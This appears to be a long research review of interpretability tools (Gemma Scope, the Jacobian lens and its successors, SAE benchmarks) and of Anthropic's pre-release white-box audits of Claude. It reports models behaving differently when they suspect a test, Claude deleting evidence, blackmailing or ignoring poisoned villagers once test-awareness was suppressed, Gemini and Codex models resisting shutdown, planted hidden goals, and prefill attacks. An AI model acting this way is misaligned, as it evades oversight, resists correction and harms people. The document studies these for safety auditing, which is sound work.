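Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 was released on 19 December 2025 and covers Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues believe it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Its CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the files if they credit the source.

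Every layer of every model has dictionaries for the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream. These dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have a residual-stream dictionary with a million. The release adds transcoders for every layer and crosscoders that span four layers. DeepMind trained some dictionaries more than once from different random starting points, so a researcher can check whether a feature turns up each time. DeepMind also trained a second version of all these tools for the chat models, using Gemma's own answers to users' prompts from public datasets.

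An outside group could not realistically have made all this. Each activation in the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so a dictionary of 256,000 features for one layer needs about 2.8 billion parameters for its encoder and decoder. One such dictionary for each of the model's 62 layers would need more than 170 billion. The full release has over a trillion parameters, and DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. That is roughly 850 times the storage that the joint review of circuit tracing gives for a full shuffle of a small Llama model's activations.

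Outsiders also lack the text that McDougall and colleagues used to train the dictionaries, which came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data. Google has not published that data. Even DeepMind had to limit its use of compute, because the compute needed to train a dictionary that spans layers grows with the square of the number of layers. The team adapted efficient code by Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders, and trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Outsiders could have trained a smaller set of dictionaries, like the one in *Llama Scope* for a single 8-billion-parameter model.

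McDougall and colleagues credit the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, secret information stored in a model, and training safer models. Gemma Scope also supplied the transcoders for circuit-tracer's first Gemma graphs. Decode Research's website Neuronpedia hosts the demos for both Gemma Scope releases, so DeepMind relies on an outside organisation to make its files usable by people who don't write code.

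DeepMind benefited most clearly from Matryoshka training, which came largely from outside the labs and, in DeepMind's words, "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". So the second release was better partly because of work that others did after the first. It is less clear that those researchers needed the first release, because absorption, one of the flaws, affects other large dictionaries too. Gemma Scope probably made such flaws easier to find, but someone would have found them anyway.

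### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. It builds on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published on the forum LessWrong in 2020. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and puts it directly through the model's last step, which scores every possible next token. This works only if the middle layer stores concepts in the same directions as the final layer, and early layers often don't.

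In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic correct for the difference. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here gives the change in each number of the final layer when a number in the middle layer changes slightly. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts, and over every token position $t$ and every position $t'$ from there onwards:

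$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final activation into token scores. The lens therefore replaces the remaining layers with one linear map.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and in the final layer the first number represents "web" and the second represents "spider". A middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), which the logit lens would read as "web". But if raising the middle layer's first number by 1 raises the final layer's numbers by 0.2 and 0.9 on average, the J-lens turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9) and reads "spider".

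The average matters because the result from a single prompt can be misleading. When the prompt is a question about how many legs the animal has, a stronger representation of "spider" in the middle layers mainly makes the model more likely to say "8". Few other texts link spiders to a number, so averaging over many prompts mostly removes this effect and leaves the tendency to say "spider".

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test on Claude with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the model, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". The lens can only show concepts that are a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

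Gurnee and colleagues credit the lens's origin, calling it a "principled refinement of the logit lens", which an outsider proposed in 2020. Anthropic used the refined version to study Claude. On 6 July 2026 it released the code, a demo for open models on Neuronpedia and commentaries it had invited from outside experts.

### The replications

Anthropic sent an advance draft to Nanda, one of the invited commentators, who works for a competitor. Nanda and two scholars in the MATS programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, could then test the lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B before writing *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. They used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which reduced the number of backward passes from about 5 million to 128,000, because each prompt needs one pass for every number in an activation. In Anthropic's own tests, even 10 prompts worked almost as well.

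The replication supported the core claims but not every result. The lens found the English word for a concept when the prompt was in another language, and the correct spelling of a misspelled word. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude. The test on two-step questions couldn't show that the model had used the intermediate step, because replacing the final answer's direction changed the output even more than replacing the intermediate step's.

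Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared format that the lens can partly read, and wanted to build a lens for auditing Gemini. But according to the review, the lens will probably produce false positives and is better suited to generating hypotheses than to confirming them. The review also casts doubt on a striking Anthropic result, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail after researchers suppressed directions such as "fake" and "fictional". Suppressing those directions may simply stop the model from writing the words, and being unable to write that a scenario is fake may be enough to change its behavior.

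The group also made a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens showed these tokens on ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Steering against the tokens made Qwen miss the pun and praise the egg's nutritional value. The result is preliminary, and the examples were hand-picked. The lens would not have shown this in a model without such tokens.

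A self-described beginner got less favourable results when comparing the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium version (355 million). More data and different settings did not change the outcome. The code passed a sensible check, giving exactly the logit lens's output when the Jacobian was set to leave activations unchanged.

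The main comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the next token that the model itself would predict. That favours the logit lens, because the J-lens is meant to find concepts the model might mention at any later point. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the text up to five tokens ahead, where it should have had the advantage. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports the opposite result on an 800-million-parameter model. It measured how early, and in how many layers, each lens revealed an answer or an intermediate concept. The J-lens scored higher even on the hardest tasks, though on poetry it scored only 0.039, against 0.031 for the logit lens.

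The two results are compatible if the J-lens works only on larger or newer models. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The failed replication is therefore a good reason not to trust the J-lens on very small models, but weak evidence against Anthropic's results on Claude.

### From the R-lens to the J++ lens

The noise in the early layers could have arisen because those layers contained nothing that the model could put into words, or because the lens read them poorly. The R-lens, public by 22 July 2026, showed that the lens caused at least some of the noise. Viswanath, an early reader, praised the R-lens for making those layers easier to interpret.

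To compute a Jacobian, software works backwards from the final layer, and errors build up along the way. The R-lens changes three rules of this backward pass, at almost no extra cost:

- It treats the factor that rescales activations between layers as a constant.
- Part of the MLP multiplies a number $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. The R-lens uses that factor as the slope. At $z = -2$ the factor is 0.12 but the true slope is −0.09, so the ordinary calculation gives the opposite sign.
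- Where the MLP multiplies two numbers, the R-lens splits the credit between them. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the ordinary calculation credits each with the whole product of 6, for a total of 12. The R-lens credits each with 3.

These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way to explain a network's output. Other researchers had already used them to improve attribution patching.

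On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" from layer 2 and the J-lens only from layer 14. For "Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. Across five kinds of test, the R-lens more often had the right intermediate concept among its top ten words. The smallest models showed no gain, but the gain grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens's direction for an intermediate concept harmed the model's answers more than removing the J-lens's, though this test had only 30 questions.

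*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of J-lenses and R-lenses for eight open models. It also includes a "template lens" for Qwen 3.6 27B that covers more than 13,000 words and phrases, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand", so a concept doesn't have to be a single token.

In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde of its fellowship programme and Jack Lindsey of its staff. The J-lens gives every token position the same weight, although some positions have very noisy slopes. Suppose an entry in the table should be 1, but a tenth of the positions give 50. The average is then 5.9. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian $J_c$ for each cluster $c$, and combines them with learned weights $w_c$:

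$$J^{++} = \sum_c w_c J_c$$

In practice the weights mostly discard the bad clusters, which would bring the entry in this example back to 1. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out meaningless tokens. In Anthropic's tests it revealed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. The J++ lens is still one linear map per layer, so anyone who uses the J-lens can replace it with the J++ lens.

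An improvement came back to Anthropic about three months after the release, with explicit credit. But people with links to the labs did much of the work on both sides of the exchange. Blank, who hosts the R-lens files, was one of Nanda's MATS scholars, so the R-lens is probably fellowship work under a DeepMind researcher. Ayonrinde was a fellow at Anthropic. Researchers outside the labs' staff contributed a lot to the exchange, but it is weaker evidence about what people without lab connections can contribute.

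### What the releases leave out

Neither lab has released the equivalent files for its best models. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma, not Gemini, and the public Jacobian lenses are for open models. Outsiders can't make their own lens for Claude even with Anthropic's code, because computing the slopes requires the weights. So when the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed on Qwen, Nanda's group couldn't rerun them on Claude to find out whether the model or the method was responsible.

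Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* complains that no lab had responded to its request to let customers see these internal readings. Mitiga sells security monitoring and would benefit from such access. Still, a company that runs Claude as an agent might reasonably want to know when the lens shows "manipulation". Labs have reasons to refuse, since a customer who can see the readings could also search for prompts that keep warning signs from appearing in them.

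DeepMind doesn't have this problem with Anthropic's method, because it can compute its own lens for Gemini. A public release may therefore help rival labs more than it helps independent auditors.

### Do releases set the agenda?

A free tool can also influence what outsiders study. A student can download a Gemma Scope dictionary in minutes but might need months to develop an alternative. DeepMind's technical paper also lists open problems the release could help with. If the labs have misunderstood how networks work, researchers who use their tools could repeat the mistake.

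In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, argues that something like this happened to the field's basic assumptions. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and so trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, when they could have studied the neurons directly. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one famous image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. The misreading began before Gemma Scope's release, which can at most have prolonged it.

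A released tool can also help people challenge the lab's earlier approach. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to study what individual neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. That weakens one of the main arguments for dictionaries, an approach Anthropic had done much to promote. However, they did the work in Anthropic's own fellowship programme, so it doesn't show that outsiders would have done the same.

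Better evidence comes from people who used the J-lens on questions that Anthropic had not answered. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for 24 stages of one model's training, which is possible because Olmo's developers publish its intermediate versions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the lens to compare language models with vision models. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), by Ostrow, Qian and colleagues at MIT and Cornell, works out which directions the lens favours. Roughly, these are directions in which a small change grows most in later layers and has a consistent effect. The lens could therefore miss a concept that the model uses only in one narrow circuit.

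The lens takes little compute, which probably explains some of this variety. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, downloaded a lens for a small Qwen model and turned it into steering vectors on a laptop. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were unreliable for behaviours that a few words can't capture. Outsiders can recompute a Jacobian lens with different rules, as the R-lens shows, but few have the compute to retrain Gemma Scope. Any influence a lab's agenda has on outside research is therefore likely to be stronger with Gemma Scope than with the lens.

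## Do the tools beat simpler methods, and did the answer change the labs' plans?

Outsiders also used Gemma Scope to test whether dictionaries work better than simpler methods. The dictionaries mostly did not, and Google DeepMind cut back its own research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) soon after the first of these results. Such comparisons matter for audits because a tool that needs a company's weights and a lot of computing power is only worth using if it finds something a prompt or simple classifier would miss.

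### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Stanford researchers, compared 15 methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, the researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers containing each concept, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Most of the methods learned from these examples, but for the SAE the researchers instead used the label to choose the feature.

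In the detection test, each method scores passages for how strongly they contain a concept. Some passages lack the concept but deliberately use a related word in a different sense. A method's result is the probability that it scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, Gemma answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

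$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, so is the overall score, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a few added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the group's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
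| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE's poor detection score came mostly from the labels. When the researchers used the examples to pick the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually had a suitable feature with a different label. Steering didn't improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, an even sharper contrast than the SAE's. The Harvard experiments on truthfulness also found that a linear probe was better at detection than steering.

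A word-counting baseline scored 0.914 on the detection test without access to the model. Wu and colleagues note that this baseline can exploit statistical patterns in text written by a language model. The high score also means that the test provides little evidence about the value of using a model's internals, because the text alone contained most of the information needed for detection.

Prompting scored about 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B and about 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while the SAE stayed near 0.17 on both. If that pattern continues, prompting's lead over the SAE would be wider on a frontier model.

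AxBench tested Gemma Scope, the dictionaries DeepMind had released, and thanked Neel Nanda of DeepMind for advice on choosing the features. Without that release, a university group would have had to train its own dictionaries first, and defenders of dictionaries could have blamed a bad result on the training.

### Did the Stanford group choose the wrong features?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used many features that could never have steered anything. Some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, and others mainly affect what the model writes next. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". Turning it up a little did nothing useful, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a hair feature in a later layer produced a sensible sentence about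 a girl whose hair was a mess.

To find features of the useful kind, Arad and colleagues turn each one up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and look at the words associated with it. If $r$ is the rank of the best-placed word, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is

$$S = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

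A feature scores about 0.8 when a word goes from almost no probability to the top of the list with a probability of 0.8. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 raised the steering scores on the two layers of Gemma 2 9B from 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench to 0.546 and 0.470.

This overstates the effect of the selection. Their version already scored 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering, so at the later layer most of the gain came from other differences in the set-up. The filter also drops concepts with weak features, which makes the remaining set easier than the full 500 that the rival methods were tested on.

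In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen from the Technical University of Denmark instead replaced the labels with the tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They looked for features that are active in posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere. When they used 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned each feature's strength separately, SAE steering came close to the LoRA result but was still worse than prompting. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking that a label is right than for running a product. How best to choose features remains unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

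The replies close a good part of the gap to fine-tuning, but prompting remains well ahead. Prompting has an advantage on AxBench that it may lack in an audit, because Google trained these models to follow instructions and the benchmark's tasks can be stated as instructions. An auditor who wants a model to stop suspecting a test can't simply tell it that there is no test, since that might make it more suspicious.

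### Probes built on dictionaries

A dictionary might be more useful for classifying activations than for changing them. If its features match real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead than one that uses raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page.

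To build each SAE probe, they found the features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually the top 16 or 128, and trained a simple classifier on those. They compared the probes with five standard methods that work on the raw activations.

With many dictionaries of different sizes, an SAE probe built on one of them will beat the standard methods on a given test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a researcher who has the five standard methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. The researcher picks the method that scores best on validation data and only then sees the test result. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and the best standard method scores 0.90, but on the test data they score 0.88 and 0.89. The researcher would pick the SAE probe and score 0.01 lower on the test than without it.

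With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average test result. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour dictionaries:

- They cut the training data, to as few as two examples.
- They made one answer rare, down to 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
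- They changed the test data, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes did not improve performance on average in any of these conditions, and they often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data changed. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods directly for flipped labels and changed test data, because the validation data would have been misleading. They also tested uses that Anthropic researchers had proposed, such as spotting faulty datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but better baselines performed equally well.

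Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT, but they wrote the paper with Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had designed DeepMind's SAEs. DeepMind therefore helped produce part of the evidence against its own approach and knew about it before publication.

### What DeepMind concluded

DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in March 2025. Google DeepMind later wrote that the team's prediction that a classifier made from a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. DeepMind mentions one partial exception, a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, but not when the text was only in English.

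People outside DeepMind had already raised a related concern. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thought papers hid this by reporting the damage on a linear scale, although a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed. Nanda agreed too, but guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

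The main defence of SAE dictionaries is that all these tests use a concept chosen in advance. Someone who wants to detect lying can collect examples of it and train a probe, but a dictionary is meant for someone who doesn't know what to look for. Wu and colleagues concede that the methods that beat the SAE need to know the concept beforehand. DeepMind's team similarly concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that a researcher with a clear question should build a dataset.

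DeepMind's example is a set of features that track whether a model knows anything about a person or thing. Steering with them changed whether the model said it didn't know. Researchers have many ways to find a vector with this effect when they are looking for one, but the search for these features made no reference to refusing to answer, so the connection was a real discovery. One example can't show how often a dictionary reveals such connections, or how often it would reveal a flaw that someone had hidden.

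### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers designed auditing games to measure whether interpretability tools beat simpler methods. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams with deeper access found the goal, and the team with ordinary access did not.

The game is better evidence for giving auditors more access than for any particular interpretability tool, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals. Google DeepMind points out that a small fraction of that data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a "fancy semantic search". A real hidden goal might not leave such documents behind.

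In a later test on the same model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. These agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with the baseline tools. They could do so without access to the suspicious training data, which the researchers had also kept out of the autoencoder's training. This is the clearest sign so far that reading activations adds something to an audit that searching the data doesn't. But Anthropic tested its own tool on a flaw it had planted itself, and the result would be stronger if someone else had planted the flaw.

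Kantamneni, who had moved to Anthropic after the critical paper on SAEs, was one of the three lead authors. Both papers require that a tool beat simple baselines on a practical task.

Methods that read a model's internals have had strong competition from simpler ones in uncovering other hidden information. A prefill attack forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" and lets it continue. DeepMind's team was surprised to find that this was the best available way to get secret knowledge out of a model, since it requires no access to activations. Activation oracles, which do read activations, did well on similar tests, so prefill attacks may not keep their lead.

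Researchers sometimes have little need for interpretability tools. DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down in the middle of a series of maths problems. White-box methods need a lot of compute on a model that large, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied, and they stopped there. Palisade, an outside research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally with the clearer prompt. DeepMind couldn't find out why, because those models are closed to outsiders, including competing labs.

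### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for safety and judge its progress by proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the final goal), such as finding a planted goal. The team recommended trying prompting, probes and steering first, and turning to complicated methods only when those fail. In an interview introduced by Robert Wiblin, Nanda had already described the most ambitious version of interpretability as probably dead.

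The reasons are partly about the models, which by 2025 showed behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks. Most existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and agents that use tools. The team was also disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, towards the ambitious goal. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured success by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, without knowing how a given error would affect any practical use. Larger dictionaries kept capturing new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, with no sign that the error would disappear.

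*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as its main example. DeepMind's team says it would have expected SAEs to make steering against such an abstract concept easier. The SAEs did no better than Anthropic's simple steering vector, after years of work on these dictionaries.

Google DeepMind's post acknowledges outside critics among nine people who made these points earlier and influenced the team. The nine include Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, whom the post elsewhere describes as outside the companies building advanced AI, and Chris Potts, a co-author of AxBench. This acknowledgement makes "credited descent" a fair grade for the idea of judging interpretability by practical tasks. The same acknowledgements also name Marks and Lindsey of Anthropic, and single out Rohin Shah, a colleague at DeepMind, for having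 been right about much of this well before the team was.

The outsiders' influence is harder to judge. AxBench appeared in January 2025, Kantamneni's paper in February and DeepMind's negative results in March. Experiments like these take months, so DeepMind had probably started its own before AxBench came out and would have got negative results anyway. AxBench may have made those results easier to believe. One long-standing sceptic commented under the December post that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and linked to earlier criticism. If the sceptic was right, the outside arguments had little effect until the lab's own experiments supported them.

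Others think the team overcorrected. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed one. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability takes extra work but has to compete with methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever beats the baseline, even if nobody understands the model any better.

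DeepMind accepts some of this. Its team members disagree about how much basic science to do, but the team wants some of the field to continue with it. The team also warns about a weakness in its own method. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, so it did not abandon dictionaries immediately.

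### Anthropic's update a year later

Anthropic's announcement of 3 December 2026 resembles DeepMind's. But while DeepMind's team explained at length what had disappointed it, Lindsey's first reason is that safety work now needs interpretability, both to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to predict how training will affect it.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the lesson of the Gemini shutdown case, where reading the model's reasoning was enough. Lindsey also cites incidents in which Claude attacked real systems or tried to cover up things it was not allowed to do. Investigators of such an incident want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and a benchmark that tests steering a model towards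 baseball has little bearing on that.

None of these reasons depends on outside criticism, so their grade is "no documented link". There was some influence between the labs, however. DeepMind's post thanked Lindsey for comments on a draft and cited the audits by Lindsey's five-person team as a model of pragmatic work. The team differed from DeepMind on method, since Lindsey found practical tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during the research. Anthropic's update therefore looks more like the whole group adopting a small team's way of working than like a copy of DeepMind's plan.

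Dictionaries remained in use after this change as well. In June 2026, Anthropic published its fellows' work on turn-averaged SAEs, which begins by calling SAEs a "valuable tool". A lab can keep using its existing dictionaries long after it stops seeing better ones as the way to understand a model.

### Was the premise wrong?

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay against superposition suggests that the results may also have been disappointing because an SAE is an inaccurate copy of something that was already readable. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the image-model circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The theory requires a later neuron to recover the car from that combination, but when Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found no neuron that does. He also knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

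The essay's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect something simple and then learns to detect related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected unrelated things. When a network has less room, its neurons cover broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type, but they don't combine cars with dogs.

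In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3 32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates count the two ends of a neuron's range separately. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

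Part of that difference must come from the definition of "one job". Cammarata says the figures change with how many weak activations one counts and how closely related two meanings must be to count as one job, and presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Almost any two meanings can look related to someone looking for a link, so the estimate would be more convincing if people had judged the neurons without knowing the theory. By contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen cite a comparison in which SAE features were closer to having a single meaning than neurons were.

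The residual stream may mix concepts together even if each neuron has a single clear meaning. Neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their outputs have to overlap there. Many of the dictionaries discussed here, including those in AxBench, were trained on the stream. Cammarata's result would then be a reason to study neurons more, but a weaker reason to stop using SAEs.

The essay implies that the ambitious goal was more realistic than DeepMind concluded and that the tool was the problem, which would count against the labs' new plans. A researcher could use AxBench to check part of this by finding the best single neuron for each of the 500 concepts and testing whether it detects the concept and steers the model better than the SAE feature did. The data and both Gemma models are public, so nobody would need a lab's permission.

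## Which outside methods lie behind the findings in Anthropic's audits of Claude?

Anthropic has used most of the tools described so far to examine Claude before release. It began in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its *System Card* (2025) for that model describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. The cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describe audits that add new tools and each repeat one experiment from the first.

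### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

Sonnet 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend. But as training went on, it wrote more and more often that it seemed to be in a test. A model that has written this rarely goes on to do harm. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test is not enough if it sometimes recognises a test without saying so.

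The team first looked for changes during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot (a saved copy from partway through training) and checked that it worked about as well on others. Then they compared how active each feature was in an early snapshot and in the final model. A feature for fake or suspicious content showed the largest increase in activity on the synthetic honeypots, a set of prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Its increase also ranked first in a test of research sabotage, third in one about financial crimes and fifth in one about blackmail. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

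The honeypot result is the most convincing of these because the team measured features on the prompts alone in that test. In the other tests, they also measured them on the model's answers, so the features may only have reflected the model's remarks about being tested.

A second comparison used only the models' outputs. Logit diff amplification, which Anthropic credits to Aranguri and McGrath at Goodfire, exaggerates the difference between an old model and a new one. If $\ell$ is the score of a possible next token, then

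$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

If "test" scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, it scores 3 in the amplified model with $\alpha = 1$. It should then take far fewer samples to find a behaviour that the new model rarely shows. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified version said earlier and more often that it was in a test. It was also blunter, and sometimes began by offering a user "a reality check".

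### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the suspicion

These comparisons don't show that the suspicion affects behaviour. To test this, the team steered against it by subtracting each of 14 directions, one at a time, from the activations at every token. Ten were dictionary features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one.

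| Test | Runs that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

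In one honeypot, Claude has been passing a company's techniques to students and learns that a scan is about to uncover this. Normally it refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. With one of the testing directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

The honeypot figures are hard to attribute to chance or to general disruption from steering, because the team also steered with ten random features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions. The sabotage result is much weaker, since a single run out of 50 is already 2%.

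Anthropic raises two other explanations that are harder to exclude. In the file-deletion case, the steered model did not reason about the deletion, so steering may have damaged its reasoning. A direction could also combine the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, although the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

The team repeated the experiment in longer conversations, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Steering with either the dictionary feature for fake content or the direction that contrasts fictional with real content increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one scenario, Claude runs a mine whose runoff poisons villages downstream. Without steering, Claude recognised that it was being tested and declined to take part. With the fake-content feature suppressed, it kept prioritising production after a clinic reported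 47 patients with acute poisoning.

Even so, no setting made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in these conversations. Its suspicion of being tested therefore explains part of its good scores, but probably not most of them. A further test on an early snapshot supports this. Among runs that never mentioned a test, the activity of the four main features only weakly predicted which runs would end badly.

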